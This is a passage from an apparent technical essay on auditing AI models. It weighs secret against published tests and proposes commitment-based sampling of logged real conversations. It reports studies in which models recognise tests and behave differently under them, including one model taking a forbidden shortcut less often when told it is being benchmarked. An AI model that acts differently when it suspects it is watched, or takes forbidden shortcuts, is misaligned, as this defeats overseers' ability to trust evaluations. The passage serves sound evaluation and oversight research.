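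The comparison with audits holds only in part. The bank's rule is designed to work even when applicants know it, because large changes would take them too much effort. Nobody has a comparable criterion for language models, where training for a known test can take little effort. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy reduced the error rate. But honest owners face the same difficulty as honest applicants when the test is secret. A company that has to guess what a safety audit measures might train its model to refuse harmless medical questions and still miss the behaviour the auditor was looking for.

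Ghalme and colleagues quote an earlier paper's warning that secrecy is "not a robust solution", since outsiders can often learn a rule from its results, as happens over repeated audits. A sensible auditor would therefore publish the property, the scoring rule and the threshold wherever the test still works once they are known, and keep secret only what can easily be replaced. For a behavioural test, that might mean publishing the kinds of request and writing new examples for each audit. If a probe stops working once owners know about it, it has to stay secret, and the auditor should plan for a leak.

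### Hiding a check from the owner and from the model

A commitment prevents the owner from changing the weights after the draw, but a model with fixed weights can still behave differently when an input looks like a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of the test runs, compared with 5% to 23% of the runs from real use.

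In the test, the models respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often than in real use, apparently because many of them misjudged the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it a purpose, right or wrong, changed the results substantially. A test can also make a model look better than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that its author calls very tentative. After peralice added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark, the share of runs in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%.

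Cryptography can't stop a model from reacting to signs of a test. That reaction is part of the computation that the proof confirms, and encryption hides the requests only from the owner, not from the model. Drawing requests at random hides which one will come next, but all million requests in a collection may share a style that the model has learned to associate with tests.

The auditor can avoid this problem by making the draw after the model has replied. The owner keeps a log of ordinary conversations and regularly publishes a commitment to it, and customers can check that their own conversations are included. A random number then selects entries, and the owner proves that the committed model wrote those replies and that they satisfy the criterion. The conversations can stay in the witness. This method gives the model no test to detect when it replies. If old conversations are instead replayed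 in a simulation, the model may detect inconsistencies in the simulated tools, as Infobae reports.

Ordinary conversations rarely contain what the auditor is looking for. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous and the model mishandles a tenth of those, only one request in a million in the log will show a failure. The auditor would then need 4.6 million samples, as the last row of the table shows.
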